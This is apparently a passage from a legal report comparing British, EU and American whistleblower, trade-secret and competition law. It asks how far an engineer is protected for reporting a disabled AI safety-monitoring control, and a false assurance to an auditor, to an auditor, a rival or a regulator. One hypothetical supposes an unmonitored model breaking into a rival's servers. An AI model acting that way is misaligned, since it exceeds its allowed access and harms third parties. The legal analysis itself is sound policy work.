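The government's *Whistleblowing* list had no AI body in November 2025. Ministers updated the list with effect from 2 June 2026, and the additions included the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security, according to its *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). Ministers are unlikely to have added an AI body, because the bodies on the list usually oversee a sector, according to the government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*, and Britain still had no dedicated AI regulator in July. That month,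 MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was calling for one. The government's AI Security Institute has strong technical expertise but relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

The engineer would therefore have to fit her report into another body's remit. The best match for the false assurance is probably the Secretary of State for Business and Trade, whose entry covers "fraud and other misconduct in relation to companies". The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers to the public from people's work, and a tribunal might interpret this to include an unmonitored AI model. The Information Commissioner would be suitable if the lapse exposed personal data. She would still be protected if she made a reasonable mistake about the remit. Under the list, workers can also go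 to their MP.

Ministers can also put private bodies on the list. The NSPCC, a children's charity, is listed for child welfare, and workers in English local government can report to the external auditor of the authority concerned. An AI developer's auditor has no such status, but the local government rule is a British precedent for letting workers take concerns to their employer's outside auditor.

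### Telling an auditor or a rival without permission

If her employer hasn't authorised the channel, the engineer's message to an auditor or a rival will usually have to qualify under section 43G. She must:

- reasonably believe that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true;
- not make the disclosure for personal gain;
- meet one of three preconditions, described below;
- act reasonably in all the circumstances.

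She easily meets the first condition for her claim about the control, because she saw the logs. She knows about the assurance to the auditor only from a colleague. If she writes to the auditor, she can tell it that this part is second-hand and let it check its own records. A rival has no such records, so making the same claim to a rival is riskier.

The condition on personal gain is mostly a problem when she reports to a rival. A competitor can offer her a job, while an auditor usually has much less to offer, and her employer's lawyers will look for evidence that she wanted one. The condition concerns her purpose, so an offer that she neither sought nor expected should not defeat her claim. But her purpose would be open to question if she had applied to the rival a week before she wrote to it, or if she holds shares in it from an earlier job.

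The simplest precondition to meet is that she has already told her employer, or a prescribed person, substantially the same thing. She can also qualify if she reasonably believes that her employer would punish her for telling either of them. Finally, she can qualify if no prescribed person covers the failure and she reasonably believes that evidence would disappear if she told her employer. That belief is easier to defend if the company has just misled its auditor, because it might also delete logs. Britain's lack of an AI regulator helps her argue that no prescribed person covers the failure, although the company could reply that the Secretary of State for Business and Trade does.

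The auditor and the rival differ most on the last condition, reasonableness. The Act requires tribunals to consider the recipient's identity, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing, and whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality the employer owes to someone else. If the worker has already made a report, the tribunal also considers what happened as a result and, if that report was internal, whether she followed the company's procedure.

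These factors favour disclosure to the auditor, which is relying on a false statement, can demand a correction, and probably has a contractual duty of confidentiality. The control may be running again, but the auditor still has the wrong information, so part of the failure is continuing. If the engineer told her manager and nobody corrected the statement, a tribunal would probably find a message to the auditor reasonable.

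A rival can't repair the control or correct the audit, may owe the engineer's employer no confidentiality, and could use the news to win customers. The engineer would have to explain why she told a rival rather than the auditor or a public body. Wanting every signatory to keep its commitments is a respectable motive, but probably not a sufficient explanation. She would have a stronger one if the rival was about to rely on the missing control, for instance by connecting its own systems to the unmonitored model.

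Section 43H removes the preconditions if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The government's *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* notes that the legislation doesn't define the phrase, so a tribunal would decide case by case. The worker must still meet the conditions on truth, personal gain and reasonableness, and the tribunal must again consider who received the report. A six-week gap that hurt nobody probably wouldn't qualify. If the unmonitored model had broken into the rival's servers, the rival would be the victim and would need the information to shut the model out. The choice of the rival as recipient would then count in the worker's favour.

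Under section 43J, a confidentiality clause is void if it would prevent a protected disclosure. The tribunal therefore has to apply the tests above, rather than the clause, to decide whether she may write to the auditor or the rival.

### Three routes in the European Union

If the engineer works in Dublin, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets the minimum protection that Ireland, like every member state, must write into its own law. Article 6 protects internal reports, external reports to a competent authority, and public disclosures. The worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach within the Directive's scope. Her motives are irrelevant, so the Directive has no equivalent of the British condition on personal gain.

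The Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. Read strictly, Article 6 protects internal reports made through such a channel, so it is unclear whether it also protects a worker who raises a concern directly with a manager. Ireland's statute protects disclosures to the employer more generally.

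Article 8(5) lets a company have a third party run its internal channel. The preamble's examples of suitable third parties include external counsel and auditors, if they can guarantee independence and confidentiality. A developer could therefore appoint its AI auditor to run the channel, which would have much the same effect as an authorised procedure in Britain. An auditor hired only to inspect the same controls is not part of the channel. A rival developer could hardly guarantee independence and confidentiality.

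The external route is more generous than New York's law because the engineer can go straight to an authority without first telling her employer. Each country chooses its own authorities. Ireland's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* added three bodies to the Irish list, for pension saving, gambling and the maritime area, but none for AI. However, a report to an EU institution about a breach within the Directive's scope gets the same protection as a report to a national authority.

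Article 15 protects a public disclosure in any of three situations:

- The worker has already reported externally, with or without an internal report first, and no appropriate action followed within the time limit. The limit for authorities is three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
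- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring a risk of retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because evidence may disappear or the authority is colluding with the company.

The engineer's distrust of her employer does not by itself meet the third condition. She would have to explain why that distrust also makes a report to an authority unsafe or unlikely to work.

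The Directive also covers people whom American statutes tend to leave out. Contractors, former workers, job applicants and board members can qualify. Someone who learns through work of a breach at another organisation can too, so an employee of the audit firm, or of a rival that takes part in joint checks, could be protected when reporting the engineer's company to an authority. The ban on retaliation extends to industry-wide blacklisting, a realistic fear in a field with few large employers.

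### Is one competitor the public?

The Directive defines public disclosure as making information "available in the public domain". A private message to one competitor doesn't obviously do that, since the competitor may have good reasons to keep it private.

But the preamble's examples of making information public include telling the media, elected officials, civil society organisations, trade unions, or "professional and business organisations". Most of these are single recipients, and none has to publish what it hears. An industry forum of AI developers is naturally described as a business organisation, so the engineer could argue that telling the forum is a public disclosure. A verifier run as a non-profit might count as a civil society organisation. She would still have to meet one of the conditions in Article 15.

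The Directive probably does not protect a private message to a single rival. A company could be called a business organisation, but the words around that phrase in the preamble suggest bodies that represent or serve a wider group. The preamble also only helps a court interpret the articles and cannot override them.

If the engineer meets the conditions of Article 15, she can post her message on social media, where every rival can read it, and keep her protection. She would probably lose that protection by sending the same message privately to one rival, even though this would do less damage to her employer's reputation. The rule makes sense if its purpose is to inform the public, but it discourages discreet warnings between developers.

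National law may protect disclosures outside the Directive's three routes. Section 10 of Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act deals with "disclosure in other cases" and, like section 43G in Britain, may cover recipients that fit none of the ordinary categories. The engineer should check it before assuming that the three routes are the only ones.

### The AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

The Directive covers breaches of EU law, so a broken promise is not enough by itself. But breaking the promise may also breach the EU's AI Act, which regulates providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, providers of the most advanced models have a duty to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the company relied on the monitoring control to meet that duty, switching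 it off may have broken the Act as well as the Joint Commitment.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* reported the Commission as saying that this protection would begin on 2 August 2026. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, an insider might have been protected before then if the matter also fell under another EU law within the Directive's scope.

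The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in late 2025, raised doubts about the date, but its delays were aimed mainly at the rules for high-risk AI systems, not at whistleblower protection. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement began on 2 August. An engineer who reports in spring 2027 can probably rely on the protection, but their lawyer should still check Article 87 and its starting date in the amended Act.

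Her most obvious recipient is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its reporting tool is open to people with a professional connection to a model provider, and to some other AI companies' insiders. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report violations in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions, all anonymously. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

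Even if the AI Office replies quickly, it may not enforce quickly. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), although it has also had formal powers to investigate since 2 August. If the office opens a dialogue with the engineer's employer within three months, the company can argue that this was appropriate action and that she does not meet Article 15's first condition for going public. She would then have to show that a dialogue was an inadequate response to a developer that had misled its auditor.

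A rival that hears about the lapse may be able to complain to the AI Office through a separate complaints tool, which is open to companies with no professional connection to the provider, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The tool covers AI systems that the office supervises directly, chiefly those built by the developer of the underlying model. Complainants must identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. The engineer gains little by going through a rival because she can report to the office directly, anonymously and with the Directive's protection.

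The tool's description requires users to have a connection to the provider but not a job in the EU, so her colleagues in London and San Francisco may also be able to use it. Whether British or Californian law would protect them for doing so is a separate question. The AI Office is not a prescribed person in Britain, but a tribunal would have little trouble finding it a reasonable recipient under section 43G. California's SB 53 does not list any foreign regulator among the recipients it covers.

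### What the Strasbourg court asks about channels

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression and binds Britain and every EU state. Under Article 10, the European Court of Human Rights has developed a whistleblower test that national courts take into account when they interpret their own statutes.

The test comes from *Guja v Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's prosecutor general's office, lost his job for giving a newspaper two letters that suggested political pressure on prosecutors. The court found a violation of Article 10. It considered whether he had another effective channel, how strong the public interest in the information was, whether the information was authentic, how much it harmed his employer, why he disclosed it, and how severe the punishment was. It expected workers to go first to a superior or a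 competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort.

*Halet v Luxembourg* (2023) applied that order more flexibly. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, had given a journalist documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements, and a Luxembourg court had convicted him and fined him €1,000. The Strasbourg court held that the conviction violated Article 10. It said that workers should normally report internally first, but may report externally first if the internal channel is unreliable, if retaliation is likely, or if the information concerns the core of the employer's business. The tax arrangements were lawful, so Halet had no illegality to report to his superiors.

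That reasoning could help someone who reports a broken voluntary commitment, since breaking one may also be lawful. It helps much less if she reports to a rival. Both Guja and Halet had gone to the press, and the court weighed the public's interest in the information against the damage to the employer. A private message to a competitor does not inform the public and may do more commercial harm. Disclosure to an auditor is easier to defend, because the auditor can act on the information while keeping it confidential.

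### Comparison with the American result

The table compares how the three systems treat the same message, assuming that its subject qualifies under each and that the engineer has the required belief. The California column combines SB 53 and section 1102.5.

| Recipient | California | Britain | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Protected | Protected | Protected, most safely through the official channel |
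| Board committee | Arguable | Protected if the company authorises it or the parent is responsible; otherwise arguable | Protected if it is part of the official channel; otherwise arguable |
| Hired auditor | Unprotected, unless she is refusing to lie | Protected if authorised; otherwise arguable, with a good case after an internal report | Protected if it runs the internal channel; otherwise probably unprotected |
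| Industry forum | Unprotected | Protected if authorised; otherwise arguable | Arguable, if she meets Article 15 |
| Rival developer | Unprotected | Arguable, but weak unless authorised | Unprotected on the likelier reading |
| EU AI Office | Doubtful | Arguable, with a strong case | Protected |
| Press or social media | Unprotected | Arguable | Protected, if she meets Article 15 |

The legal systems differ most in how they treat reports to the auditor and going public. In Britain and the EU, a company can make its auditor a protected recipient by changing its own reporting procedure, whereas in California that would probably require amending the statute.

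*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) advises against including the European rule on public disclosure in American bills because it would be unprecedented there. "Unprecedented" is too strong, given New York's section for health care workers and the federal rule applied in *MacLean*, but the advice may still be a sensible judgement about what American legislators would accept for private AI companies. The paper recommends covering internal reports and reports to law enforcement, regulators, attorneys general and members of Congress, which would still leave out private auditors and rival developers.

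Britain gives employees a wider choice of recipients but a harder test of causation. An employee who claims unfair dismissal must generally show that the protected disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, whereas in California it need only have contributed. If the London engineer writes to both a prescribed person and a rival, her employer can defeat her claim by persuading the tribunal that it dismissed her mainly for contacting the rival. The Directive's test is easier for her to meet. Once she shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and her employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. Her message to the rival could still provide those grounds.

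## Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and taking documents

The whistleblower statutes mostly protect the engineer's job, and they don't necessarily stop her employer from suing her over what she revealed. Whether it can sue depends mainly on trade-secret law and the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined.

An insider can be protected from a trade-secret claim without being protected from retaliation. If she shows company files to her own lawyer, a federal immunity can bar a trade-secret claim, but neither of California's lists of recipients for protected reports includes a lawyer. If she tells a rival only that a safety control was off, she may have revealed no trade secret, but the company can still fire her.

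### What the company would have to prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court when someone misappropriates its trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a trade secret broadly, as any kind of business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

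The company could argue that even the engineer's short message has economic value, because a rival would gain by telling customers about the lapse. A court would probably be reluctant to treat an embarrassing lapse as a trade secret for that reason alone. The company would have a much stronger case if she explained how the control detects dangerous behaviour, or attached logs that show how the model works.

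The company must then show misappropriation, which includes disclosing a secret without the owner's consent after learning it under a duty of secrecy. The engineer learned about the control at work, under such a duty. If her message contains a secret, sending it to an outsider without the company's consent is misappropriation, and the company doesn't have to prove that she stole anything or wanted money.

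A company that wins can get an injunction and recover its losses and any unjust enrichment. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can also award extra damages of up to twice that amount, plus legal fees.

### The immunity for whistleblowers

Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code gives individuals immunity from civil and criminal liability under every federal and state trade-secret law. The engineer qualifies if she meets three conditions:

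- She tells a lawyer or a government official at any level. The information can reach the official "directly or indirectly".
- She makes the disclosure in confidence.
- She makes it "solely" to report or investigate conduct that she suspects is illegal.

A related rule covers secrets in court filings under seal.

A confidential letter about a suspected violation qualifies whether it goes to the state attorney general or to the leaders of the SI Force. It doesn't matter here whether the task force counts as an "authority", because its leaders are federal officials. The staff of the EU's AI Office are not federal, state or local officials, so an engineer in San Francisco who sent trade secrets through the office's anonymous tool would have no American immunity.

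She doesn't need immunity to tell her manager or the board committee, since the secret stays with its owner.

A disclosure to a rival fails every part of the test. The rival is not an official or an attorney, and it has no duty to her employer to keep the message confidential. It also can't enforce the law, so telling it about a violation is hardly "reporting" in the ordinary sense. If she hoped the rival would put pressure on her employer, she would struggle to show that reporting was her only purpose. Writing to the rival's general counsel probably wouldn't help. Although the text says "an attorney" rather than "her attorney", a company's lawyer works for the company and would normally have to tell it what she wrote.

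Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, explained these limits in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Congress chose officials and attorneys because both already have duties to keep secrets, so whistleblowers could report to them without commercially harming the trade secret's owner. An industry forum fits that reasoning about as poorly as a rival developer does, because its members compete with the whistleblower's employer.

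The hired auditor comes closer. It probably has a contractual duty of confidentiality, and its job is to investigate, but it is a private firm. The engineer's best argument is that the auditor was her indirect route to an official. That argument would be reasonable if the auditor had agreed to pass such reports to the attorney general and she wrote to it for that purpose. Without such an arrangement, the auditor might raise the matter only with her employer, and no official would hear about it.

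A disclosure about a broken voluntary commitment may also fail the last condition, whoever receives it. If the engineer tells the attorney general only that her employer broke a promise made at the White House, she has not described a violation of law. She can avoid this by naming the law she suspects the company of breaking, such as SB 53 or the law of fraud. She doesn't have to be right, because the statute requires only a suspected violation. The statute also covers investigating as well as reporting, so she can first take the facts to a lawyer and ask whether the company may have broken a law.

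### How courts have applied the immunity

The first reported decision, *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), went against the employee. Timothy Loftus was a director at Unum, an insurance company that was investigating its own claims practices. Cameras filmed him carrying boxes and a shopping bag of documents out of the office. He gave the documents to his lawyer, and Unum sued him for misappropriating trade secrets and for conversion (taking someone else's property).

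Loftus asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade-secret claims because of the immunity. The court refused because it treated the immunity as a defence he had to support with evidence, and nobody had yet established what he took, whether his lawyer had all of it, or whether he planned to use it for anything else. The court also ordered him and his lawyer to return the documents and destroy their copies. That order rested on the conversion claim alone, as Trading Secrets' *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016) points out, so immunity under trade-secret law would not have prevented it.

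Menell thought the decision badly wrong. He argued that immunity is supposed to spare a whistleblower the lawsuit itself, and that the court's approach lets an employer force a whistleblower through litigation merely by questioning their motives. He is right about the purpose, but the word "solely" makes motive part of the test, and it is difficult to see how a court could always decide motive without evidence. Later courts have mostly followed *Unum* on this point. WilmerHale (2024) found that they regularly require the defendant to establish the immunity.

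*Christian v. Lannett* (2018) is less instructive. Mintz's *District Court Grants Protection under DTSA Whistleblower Immunity for First Time* (2018) described it as apparently the first case to grant the immunity, but a later court gave the decision little weight because the disclosure took place under a court's discovery order.

That later court was the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, and its decision in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021) is much more useful to an AI insider. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, which provided outside audit services to the energy company FirstEnergy. After prosecutors indicted an Ohio politician in a scandal that also involved a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. The companies said he took 57 files after Clearsulting fired him, and that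 some were unrelated to his work.

The court dismissed the trade-secret claims without waiting for evidence. The companies' own complaint included a letter in which Pircio's lawyer said that Pircio had shared the files only with the lawyer and, through him, with the government. The companies suggested that Pircio might have had other motives, but the court held that impure motives made no difference when nobody alleged that he had shared the files more widely. It also held that the immunity covered how he had acquired the files, since it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower for handing over a document but not for obtaining it.

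*Pircio* also shows that an auditor's employee can report a client's secrets to the government through a lawyer. It doesn't settle whether an insider can use an auditor as an intermediary, because Pircio's intermediary was an attorney, a recipient the statute already covers.

If the engineer reports to an official and then tells a rival, the immunity covers only the report to the official. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a Utah court accepted that the immunity protected disclosures to a lawyer and the Department of Justice about suspected health care fraud. It refused to apply the immunity to claims that the defendants had also used the information to solicit patients and encourage malpractice suits.

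### Describing the lapse or handing over the logs

The engineer could say that the logs show a six-week gap, or she could attach the logs. Attaching them would make her more convincing but expose her to more legal claims, including conversion and breach of contract.

Courts look closely at how much an employee took. WilmerHale cites *Thermo Fisher v. Arthur* (2023), in which a Missouri court refused to extend immunity to thousands of documents when arguably only a fraction related to the alleged violations. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), an employee who learned that her employer was investigating her hours forwarded dozens of confidential documents to her personal email and photographed others. She had also complained to a state agency, but the California court couldn't tell whether she had complained in confidence, so it let the trade-secret claim continue.

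Employees can also lose their protection from dismissal by taking documents carelessly. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out six factors for deciding whether job discrimination law protects an employee who hands over documents. They include how the employee got the documents, who received them, how relevant they were, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking company policy. Niswander lost her case after giving her lawyers confidential files that did not support her claim of unequal pay.

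Courts in California can be more sympathetic. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the bank BofI, copied records and gave some to federal regulators, and BofI sued him. In 2017 a federal court in San Diego refused to throw out his whistleblower defences, because enforcing the confidentiality agreement might conflict with public policy if what he took was reasonably necessary for his whistleblowing. That reasoning would help an engineer who copied six weeks of logs for a regulator, but not one who downloaded the whole monitoring system in case it was useful.

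How the engineer gets into the files also matters, because the immunity does not excuse "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Pircio avoided liability under the federal computer-crime statute because he used permissions he already had, and the court read the statute as aimed at hackers. Later in 2021, the Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States*. Borrowing a colleague's password would be much riskier for the engineer than opening logs she checks every day.

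If she reports to the auditor, she can usually avoid the problem by telling it which system to examine and which dates to ask about. The auditor can then use its own contractual rights to demand the logs. A rival has no such right, so she would have to supply the proof herself.

### Criminal liability

Telling an auditor the truth is unlikely to be a crime under trade-secret law. The criminal provision, section 1832, applies only if the person intends to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. The person must also intend or know that this will injure the owner, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains. An individual convicted under the provision faces up to ten years in prison.

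The engineer would be at greater risk of prosecution if she sent a rival the design of the monitoring control. A prosecutor could argue that she knew it would save the rival research costs, even if she said she wanted the rival to understand the safety failure. That argument would be easier to make if she had a pending job application with the rival or owned shares in it. The section also criminalizes attempt and conspiracy, so she could be prosecuted even if the rival deleted the file unread.

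Prosecutions for trade-secret theft are fairly rare. According to WilmerHale, prosecutors charged 47 people nationwide between 2019 and 2022. Someone who reports a safety lapse in good faith is more likely to face a civil suit or dismissal than prosecution.

### What the rival risks by reading the message

A rival can misappropriate a secret just by acquiring it, if it knows or has reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means. Those means include breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to do so. The rival can also be liable for using or disclosing a secret that it should know came from someone who owed such a duty. If an engineer at another frontier developer emailed it a secret, the rival would have difficulty claiming it didn't know the engineer owed that duty, because it almost certainly makes its own engineers sign confidentiality agreements.

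The immunity would do little for the rival, because it protects individuals who disclose secrets, not companies that receive or use them. Before 2016, the criminal statute exempted anyone who reported a suspected violation to a government body with authority over it. The current exemption refers only to disclosures that fit the new immunity, so a rival that forwarded the engineer's logs to a regulator in its own name would have no clear statutory exemption.

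The attached documents make the engineer's report convincing, but they could also make the rival less willing to read it. A careful general counsel at the rival company would tell colleagues not to open the attachments and might send them back.

xAI and OpenAI, both signatories of the Joint Commitment, have already been in court over information that an employee allegedly took from one to the other. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken source code and other secrets with them. A judge dismissed the original complaint in February 2026. The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

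Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version too on 15 June 2026, this time with prejudice, so xAI could not file it again. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that asking candidates about past work was routine and should not by itself expose an employer to liability. OpenAI said Li never worked for it and it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI was still suing Li separately, and he denied wrongdoing.

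The ruling helps a company that receives secrets without asking for them or recognising them, but it helps much less if an insider says she works for a competitor and attaches its logs. The separate suit against Li shows that the engineer could face a claim even if the company that received her information did not.

### Which confidentiality clauses are void

Even if her message contains no trade secret, it probably contains confidential information under her employment contract. The immunity in section 1833(b) applies to trade-secret law and doesn't mention contract claims. The court in *Pircio* limited the contract claim too, but because the employee's agreement incorporated the immunity. Such language is common because the statute requires employers to give notice of the immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from an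 employee who received no notice.

Several other laws stop employers from using contracts to block reports:

- SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from giving protected information to the recipients on its list, according to FindLaw. The older ban in the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) covers any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents disclosure to that section's recipients.
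- The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding direct communication with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.
- Britain's section 43J does the same for protected disclosures.

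Each of these protections makes the confidentiality clause unenforceable only for the reports it covers. An agreement that can't be enforced against an engineer for writing to the attorney general can still be enforced against her for writing to a rival developer.

Another California law, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, might help with the second letter. It restricts agreements that stop employees from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", and it does not specify who may receive the disclosure. Legislators were mainly concerned with harassment and discrimination, but the wording extends to other conduct that an employee reasonably believes is unlawful. The engineer could argue that this includes a fraudulent statement to an auditor. The section would not cover a broken promise that violated no law, and it does not require a company to keep employing someone who writes to its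 competitors.

The table shows whether a California employer could successfully sue her, assuming she is a covered employee and reports a suspected violation of law in confidence.

| Recipient | Over a trade secret | Over other confidential information |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | No | No |
| Board committee | No | Unlikely |
| Hired auditor | Probably, unless the auditor is her route to an official or the company has consented | Arguable, depending on what the company told staff about the audit |
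| Industry forum | Yes, unless the company has consented | Probably, unless section 12964.5 applies |
| Rival developer | Yes, unless the company has consented | Probably, unless section 12964.5 applies |
| SI Force | No | Unlikely |
| State attorney general | No | No |

### Two disputes at OpenAI

A company can deter insiders with a contract it never goes to court to enforce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested equity and his freedom to criticise the company. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). LawAI points out that the agreement would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts.

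OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the provisions from future contracts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. But Kokotajlo had to decide whether to sign before he had that assurance, and an employee in that position can't safely assume the company won't carry out its threat. A promise not to disparage the company also covers criticism made to a regulator, an auditor or a rival, unless the contract or the law makes an exception.

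Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal is closer to the engineer's case because it involved sending a document to outsiders. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and The Information reported that the company accused him of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material, and that this was normal practice at OpenAI. He said the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent board members a memo saying OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he said the company told him this memo was why it fired him instead of giving him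 a warning.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised internally and with the board did not lead to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security.

If his account is accurate, the memo to the board was the easier disclosure to defend, although California's general whistleblower statute would still have required him to show a suspected violation of law. The statute did not protect sharing the planning document with outside researchers, because they are not on its list of protected recipients and asking for feedback is not reporting a violation. His best defense to a claim over the document would have been that OpenAI implicitly allowed this kind of sharing.

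### The European exception that names no recipient

In the EU, the engineer could defend herself against a trade-secret claim even if she had told a rival. Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive (European Union, *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*) requires national courts to dismiss a claim if the person disclosed the secret "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. The exception does not specify who must receive the disclosure. It also covers misconduct that is not illegal, so it could apply to a broken voluntary commitment.

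She would still have to explain why telling a competitor served the public. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) refers to disclosures that reveal "directly relevant" misconduct, so a short account of the lapse would be easier to defend than a copy of the monitoring software. The preamble also lets courts excuse someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met the directive's test.

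Unions and employers both worried about the breadth of the exception when the Directive was under discussion. According to the European Federation of Journalists, Martin Jefflén, president of the trade union body Eurocadres, thought the phrase "general public interest" was so general that it could easily land whistleblowers in court. German employers complained in BDI/BDA's *Trade secrets* (2016) that the protection for informants was too strong. Jefflén's worry seems more relevant to the engineer, who would have a good defence but might have to pay for a trial to establish it.

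The exception also doesn't protect the Dublin engineer's job. The EU's separate whistleblower directive probably doesn't cover a private message to one competitor, so she might defeat the trade-secret claim and still lose her job. If she instead reports to an authority or through an official internal channel, and meets the directive's conditions, her disclosure of trade secrets is lawful under that directive.

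In London, she would rely on older confidentiality case law. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967), a former sales manager at a laundry company had given a newspaper documents about alleged price-fixing. The Court of Appeal refused to strike out his defence that he had exposed misconduct in the public interest. Lord Denning said that a disclosure should normally go to someone with a proper interest in receiving it, which could sometimes include the press. An auditor relying on a false statement clearly has such an interest, but a rival would need an interest beyond curiosity about a competitor.

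### Permission from the owner

Disclosing a trade secret is not misappropriation if the owner has given "express or implied consent". A developer can therefore allow its staff to tell an auditor, an industry forum or even a rival about a failed safety control, including secret details. An employee who stays within the terms of that permission needs no immunity and doesn't have to identify a violation of law. Consent can therefore protect reports of broken voluntary commitments, which section 1833(b) may not cover.

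Written permission is much safer than implied permission. A company that tells staff to answer an auditor's questions has probably consented to truthful answers, but it could deny that it consented to an unprompted email with logs attached. As Aschenbrenner's account of normal practice at OpenAI shows, an employee may think custom allows a disclosure and learn that the company disagrees only when it fires them.

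A company can also consent to a disclosure without promising not to retaliate. In Britain, a report made under a procedure the employer has authorised can count as a report to the employer, but the American recipient lists have no equivalent rule. The engineer would want the company to promise in the same document not to sue or punish her.

A developer can consent only to the disclosure of secrets it controls. If the logs also reveal a cloud provider's technology or a customer's confidential data, the engineer may need permission from that provider or customer too.

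## Competition law when the report goes to a rival or an industry forum

A developer can permit its staff to tell a rival or a forum about a failed safety control. But if the companies arrange to pass such reports between them, competition law limits what they may agree to.

In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". As *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains, courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses a private lawsuit pays triple damages, and executives who fix prices can go to prison.

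Either way, there must be an agreement. It doesn't have to be written, and courts can infer it from how companies behave. But in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) the Supreme Court required evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", and a company that reacts on its own to news about a competitor hasn't made such a commitment.

### How courts judge exchanges of information

Competitors can break section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, what they had last charged particular customers. The Supreme Court found a violation because the exchange tended to stabilise prices. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), it added that such exchanges are not automatically unlawful and their effect on competition depends on the structure of the industry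 and the nature of the information.

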